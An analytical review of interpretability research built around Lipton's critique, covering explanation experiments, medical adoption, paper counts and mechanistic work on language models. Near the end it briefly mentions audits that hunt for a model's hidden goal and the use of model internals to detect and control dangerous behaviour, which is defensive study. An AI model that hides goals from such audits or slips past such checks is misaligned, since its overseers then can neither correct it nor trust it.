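### Explanations as lessons

Lipton later co-wrote studies that test post-hoc explanations against a stated objective. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) start from the idea that an explanation should help someone predict what a model will do next. For convenience, they replace the person with a student model, which learns to imitate a teacher model that classifies film reviews. The student sees which words most influenced the teacher's classifications during training, but not during the test. Otherwise an explanation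 could simply give away the teacher's answer, for instance by always marking the first words of a positive review and later words of a negative one.

Pruthi and colleagues compared seven methods of feature attribution, a type of post-hoc explanation that scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. The best raised agreement with the teacher by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points for students built much like the teacher, and by up to 7 points for an older type of network. With 1,000 training reviews, one student's agreement rose from 91.5% to 93.9%. With LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single prediction, the same student's agreement was 91.3%. Most pairs of methods shared less than a third of the words they ranked as most important. The results show that some explanations contain information about a model, though a machine that learns from thousands of examples can use information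 that a person might not.

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave a similar task to 173 people, who guessed the verdicts of models that detect fake hotel reviews. People detect such reviews only slightly better than chance. Participants practised on 20 reviews, most with explanations, then took a test on 10 without explanations. No explanation significantly improved their guesses. Even for a linear model, people who had seen the weight of every word guessed right 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who hadn't.

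Participants also had to reword each review, without changing the hotel stay it described, so that the model became less sure of its verdict. When the model was linear, seeing its weights helped them lower its confidence by about three more points, a difference of borderline statistical significance. When it was a neural network, neither of two common attribution methods helped in the test. Participants did best after practising with highlights and telltale words from a linear model trained to imitate the network. They reversed 31.6% of the network's verdicts, compared with 12.4% for people given no explanations. Arora and colleagues thus found that people learned more about the network from a separate, simpler model than from explanations computed from the network itself. This fits Lipton's view that an explanation can be informative without showing how a model works.

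It also points to a conflict that Lipton doesn't spell out. Someone who can reverse the verdict on a review without changing the facts in it has learned what a writer of fake reviews would want to know. Informing people about a model makes it easier to fool, and a model that people fool does not transfer. A lender has the same problem when it tells applicants which inputs count. This is the closest of the clashes discussed here to a conflict in principle, because it's hard to inform honest people without also informing dishonest ones. The conflict is weaker when inputs are hard to fake, or when applicants can change them only by becoming better borrowers.

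Developers who mainly want transferability can also pursue it without explaining anything. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had people edit texts just enough to change the correct label, then trained models on both versions. Words that appear in both versions don't indicate which label is right, so the model learns to rely on them less.

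### From online tasks to hospitals

Most participants in these experiments were online workers doing an unfamiliar task. They earned a few dollars at most, except in the 90-minute hotel study, which paid about $20. Bansal and colleagues' review-judging sessions took 13 minutes on average. The researchers removed ambiguous reviews and told people after each answer whether it was right. A doctor may not learn whether a decision was right for months, if ever, but may also work with the same model for years and learn how it tends to behave. It's not obvious whether explanations would help more or less under those conditions.

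In the apartment study, asking people for their own estimate first was apparently enough to remove the harm that visible weights did, so results in a hospital may depend on when in the working day a doctor sees the prediction. The AI was wrong on 8 of the 50 reviews, which gave people plenty of practice in catching its mistakes, whereas users of a system that fails once in a thousand cases get almost none. The neural networks in these language tasks were also far weaker than current models. No experiment followed a real decision to its consequences, so none could show whether explanations led to better treatment or fairer bail.

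### The doctor example

Lipton's worry about doctors assumes that transparent models predict less accurately and that less accurate predictions mean worse care. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin rejects the first assumption as a general rule, arguing that developers can often get an interpretable model without giving up accuracy. Some of the figures above are consistent with this. The two-feature apartment model was nearly as accurate as the eight-feature one, and the linear model for fake reviews scored 87.8% against the neural network's 89.8%. But people who saw the linear model's weights still couldn't predict its verdicts, so it lacked simulatability even though it was open to inspection.

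Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, question the second assumption. Patients benefit only from what doctors do with a prediction, so a less accurate model that doctors use well may lead to better outcomes. Suppose doctors alone are right in 80 cases out of 100. An opaque model is right in 95, but doctors follow it only half the time. An interpretable one is right in 90, and doctors follow it nine times in ten. If doctors are equally likely to follow a model whether it is right or wrong, they will be right in 87.5 cases with the opaque model and 89 with the interpretable one. If they followed the opaque model three times in four, they would be right in about 91 cases, more than with the interpretable one.

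The experiments give this argument only partial support. In the apartment study, people followed the simple, visible model no more closely than the opaque one. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's advice whether it was right or wrong, which helps only if the model is better than the doctor. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues didn't test whether people would agree to use a model at all, but they think simple models might have an advantage there. If doctors refuse to use an opaque model, its accuracy doesn't help their patients.

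Grote argues that opacity matters only where it stops models from generalising or clinicians from deciding well. If so, simplicity is not a benefit in itself. A hospital choosing between the two models would have to compare how patients fare under each, and its doctors' stated preference would matter only as evidence of how they will use the models.

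## Whether papers say which goal they serve: counts and surveys

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton complains that people propose interpretability as a remedy but "few articulate precisely" what it means or why it is important. These are separate complaints, because a paper can define the word without explaining why it matters, or the reverse. Lipton read selected papers and did not count how many did either, so "few" could mean 2% or 30%.

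Lipton returned to the subject a year later in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017). The title comes from a story he kept hearing at conferences, in which a researcher builds an accurate model, a doctor rejects it, and the researcher concludes that doctors need interpretable models. Lipton objects that these researchers haven't asked what end interpretability would serve, and that few have asked the doctors what they want. No explanation technique can meet some demands. For example, if people insist that whoever decides on loans must understand what a loan is, a supervised model can't qualify, because it has no such understanding.

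Lipton's remedy in the earlier paper was to fix a specific definition of interpretability and, for post-hoc explanations, to name an objective and show that the explanations achieve it. In the 2017 essay, he also blamed academic incentives, since machine-learning conferences seldom published position papers. This has since changed, and two of the counts below come from position papers at ICML, which hosted the workshop where he presented his argument in 2016.

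### Definitions and effects in 617 papers

For *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences between 2023 and 2025. The questions were about what authors claimed, not whether the claims were correct.

| What the authors claimed | Share of papers |
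|---|---|
| A new method as the main contribution | 77% |
| Experiments showing a concrete downstream effect | 76% |
| A test of faithfulness | 56% |
| A user study | 11% |
| A formal mathematical definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% |

The last row supports Lipton, because about nine in ten papers don't claim to define their subject formally. However, Lipton asks for a specific definition, which doesn't have to be mathematical. "A person can work through every calculation in ten minutes" would meet his standard, so more than 11% of the papers may meet it too.

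In a review titled *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) found 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features, which are model inputs that people can understand. In 49 of them, the authors claimed that their method produced such features, but only 18 of the 49 gave any concrete definition, even counting definitions in words.

The usual definition of an interpretable feature, one that a person created or that is described in readable language, also turned out to be a poor one. Zytek and colleagues worked with social workers who use a model with over 400 such features to help screen reports of child abuse. Wording such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE" confused the social workers, and they distrusted features that seemed unrelated to abuse, such as whether the family received food aid. Lipton wanted more researchers to work with a model's users in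 this way.

The 76% in the table counts against Lipton, since authors who demonstrate a downstream effect have presumably served some purpose. The question's examples were debugging, better performance and finding spurious correlations. But it doesn't measure whether authors named a goal. They might report better accuracy as a bonus without saying why anyone needed interpretability. Others might state that patients must be able to contest a diagnosis, but get a "no" because they ran no experiment on it. The question about definitions doesn't measure this either, since authors can define interpretability without saying why it matters.

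The language model's accuracy is also uncertain. Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen items themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 69% and 97%, and the check covers barely more than one item per question. Errors matter most for questions where "yes" is rare. If the language model got 12% of its answers about definitions wrong, it would report definitions in about 12% of papers even if there were none. That is a worst case, since the errors may well be concentrated in vaguer questions.

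Moshkovitz and colleagues end with a five-point checklist that is close to Lipton's remedy but more detailed. They say authors should define their goal precisely, with its use and users in mind. Authors should also make falsifiable claims, test faithfulness, describe a real application, and evaluate the explanations in that setting with people. In the checklist, they warn against "vague claims like 'helps trust'". It would have been useful to check the 617 papers against the first point, but none of the 20 questions covers it.

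Moshkovitz and colleagues respond to the objection that definitions can come later, as theory came after working methods in deep learning. They reply that deep-learning researchers could see their models' predictions improving, while researchers on explanations have no comparable signal of progress. This seems right, and it is a reason to name the objective early, because without one nobody can tell whether a new explanation method is better than the last.

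### Reviews that sort papers by goal

Arrieta and colleagues came closer to counting goals in a 2019 survey also called *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*. They took Lipton's five goals, added four more, and listed the papers they had reviewed under each. Many papers appear under several goals, and counting the entries gives 111 papers for informativeness, 50 for transferability, 14 for fairness, 9 for trust and 7 for causality. Arrieta and colleagues say that almost none of the papers fully agree on what an explainable model should achieve, which supports Lipton's claim that the motives differ.

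The two largest counts, for informativeness and transferability, use broader categories than Lipton's. Informativeness includes papers that extract rules from a model to show what it does internally. Lipton would call that a form of transparency and still ask what it was for. Transferability includes understanding a model to reuse it or improve its performance, which is broader than his goal of a model that keeps working when conditions change. The sorting also seems rather loose, since Lipton's own paper is listed under trust, transferability, informativeness and fairness but not under causality, even though it has a section on causality.

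*A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) covers 24 papers, many of them on predicting which code contains bugs. The reviewers recorded the objectives that authors stated or implied. They found "improvement" in 20 papers, accountability in 6, understanding in 3, and fairness in 2. They call "improvement" ambiguous because some authors used explanations to make a model perform better, while others counted having an explanation as the improvement. The second use is circular as a justification for interpretability.

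Neither review gives the number of papers without a stated goal, and the software review also includes goals that authors only implied. There seems to be no published count of papers that name a goal specifically enough to test. Lipton's complaint that few authors say why interpretability matters may well be true, but it is based mostly on his own reading.

### What people who use explanation methods want

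Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc explanation methods in a recent project. When asked about the intended goal of the explanations, 58.8% chose understanding patterns in data, 58.8% chose enhancing trust, 52.9% chose debugging and improving models, and 8.8% chose complying with regulations. Respondents could choose several goals and chose nearly two on average.

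The survey supports Lipton's view that people want different things from interpretability, and it also shows that one person often wants several at once. It doesn't measure how common his five goals are, because causality, transferability and fairness weren't separate options. Someone hoping to find causes would probably have chosen "patterns in data", as would someone who only wanted to explore a dataset.

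The 34 respondents are also mostly people who produce explanations, with 24 working in academia and 6 in industry. A doctor who refuses to accept a model's diagnosis would receive explanations, and the survey doesn't cover what such a doctor would want.

Of the 34 respondents, 26 said the method had helped moderately or significantly. Yet 15 said they hadn't known how to check the quality of the explanations, and only 4 had run a user study to check whether the explanations were correct. Twenty had wanted to enhance trust, so at least 16 of them had not run such a study, though some may have measured trust separately.

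### How many researchers test explanations on people

The largest count of such tests gives the lowest figure, 0.7% of papers. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research publications. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases suggesting tests on people, read the 253 papers that matched, and judged that 128 reported such a test.

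The true share is probably a good deal higher than 0.7%, which is best treated as a minimum. The search looked for "human", "user" or a similar word just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "feedback", "interview", or a form of "evaluate" or "validate". "Study" isn't on the list, so an abstract announcing "a user study with 200 participants" would not match unless it also contained one of the other phrases. Neither would one saying that radiologists had tried the system. Some authors also leave their user study out of the abstract, and Suh and colleagues did not read the remaining 18,001 papers.

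Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. If all 607 belonged in the Scopus collection, they would make up 3.3% of it.

The 11% that Moshkovitz and colleagues report is higher partly because they checked every paper instead of relying on phrases in the abstract. They also looked only at three selective conferences, where most of the papers propose a new explanation method. The Scopus collection covers far more of the literature and presumably includes many papers that only apply an existing method. When Moshkovitz and colleagues repeated their count at two 2025 conferences, one on computer vision and one on language, about 19% of the relevant papers claimed a user study. The share varies between these samples but is low in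 all of them.

Developers can test whether a model transfers without running a user study, so a paper that lacks one may still have evidence. A user study also doesn't necessarily test a goal. Suh and colleagues found that researchers often asked participants something like "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?", which shows whether people will apply an undefined word to the system. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies lack a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but contain no real information about the model. Without a placebo, researchers can't tell whether people benefited from the information in the explanation or were just reassured by having one.

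In *What's meant by explainable model*, Mainali and Weber (2023) examined 187 papers in which researchers applied a model to a practical problem, added a post-hoc explanation method, and called the result explainable. They searched for papers mentioning LIME or SHAP, two popular feature-attribution methods. In 81% of the papers, the researchers hadn't evaluated the explanations at all, although even a case study would have counted as evaluation. This is good evidence for Lipton's complaint that researchers claim interpretability "axiomatically", at least among people who apply off-the-shelf methods.

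### Specifying the task

In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman describes a stricter version of Lipton's remedy that she developed with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun. Under this version, researchers who propose an explanation method should specify a task the method improves and a model of how people will use it. They should state the task as a decision problem, with a set of possible actions and a rule for scoring each one.

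This lets researchers calculate in advance how much an explanation could help. Suppose that treating every patient is the right decision 90% of the time, and that an ideal decision-maker who made full use of each patient's record would be right 92% of the time. An explanation that only helps doctors use the record better can then improve on treating everyone by at most two percentage points. If an experiment finds no benefit, the reason may be that the task left too little room for improvement, rather than that the explanation was poor.

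Hullman's method needs a scoring rule, but Lipton argues that people ask for interpretability when they can't write down everything they care about. In a reply to a reader, Hullman agrees that a fuller account should cover explanations that are useful because they show that the decision problem itself is wrong. Her method suits a doctor choosing a treatment better than a defendant who wants to dispute the grounds for a bail decision.

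### Research on the internals of language models

Much of the newer work is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Moshkovitz and colleagues say their criticism isn't aimed at research on model internals whose main purpose is scientific understanding. But 19% of their 617 papers were mainly about mechanistic interpretability, so their percentages include at least some work they exempt.

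Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that many researchers hope to use knowledge of a model's internals to detect and control dangerous behaviour. In one exercise, teams audited a model to find its hidden goal, as practice for finding one that arises unintentionally in a future model. Other researchers want a complete account of how a model computes its outputs, because they think partial knowledge can't rule out hidden failures. A third group mainly wants to explain how abilities develop during training.

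Barez and colleagues sort the field into six "orientations", which they distinguish partly by goal. Two of these, having models explain themselves and automating the analysis, are research methods rather than goals. Someone who automates the search for a model's internal mechanisms still has to say why they want to find them.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over the aims of interpretability research. Some researchers hold that safety is the only practical goal that matters, and some worry that work on improving performance could do harm as well as good. Others defend research driven by curiosity, because nobody knows yet which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues favour a broader set of practical goals, including debugging and better performance, and accept that some work will have no immediate use. The first step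 in their checklist for researchers is "Define a clear goal", and the next is to identify the audience.

They also report that for 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer objected that the work wasn't actionable enough. Researchers had chosen to submit these papers to a workshop on that theme, so the problem may be more common elsewhere.

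Only some of these aims fit Lipton's five goals. Debugging isn't on his list, but auditing a model for hidden goals fits trust, in the sense of confidence that the model will serve the real objectives. Auditing also involves transferability, because a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently in use.

Scientific understanding of the model fits Lipton's five goals worst. His causality goal concerns the world outside the model, such as whether smoking causes cancer, while researchers who study model internals usually ask which parts of a network cause its output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals, which compares the wording of each claim with the strength of the method behind it. A claim could pass that test without anyone learning anything from it about the world outside the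 model. But Orgad and colleagues cite work that matches Lipton's informativeness goal almost exactly, in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters.

In his definitions, Lipton assumes that people examine a model for the sake of some other use they have for it, whereas some of these researchers treat the model as the thing to be explained. These researchers still need a specific claim that could be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper reports that common interpretability methods can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It recommends that researchers state which questions about the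 network an explanation should answer, and compare their findings with results from untrained networks.

Researchers who offer understanding as a route to safety or control have named an objective, so Lipton's demand for evidence applies fully to them. Barez and colleagues say it isn't clear that current methods can adequately deal with the failures that ordinary behavioural tests miss. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark for steering a language model's behaviour, on which writing a better prompt or training the model further often worked better than methods based on its internals.
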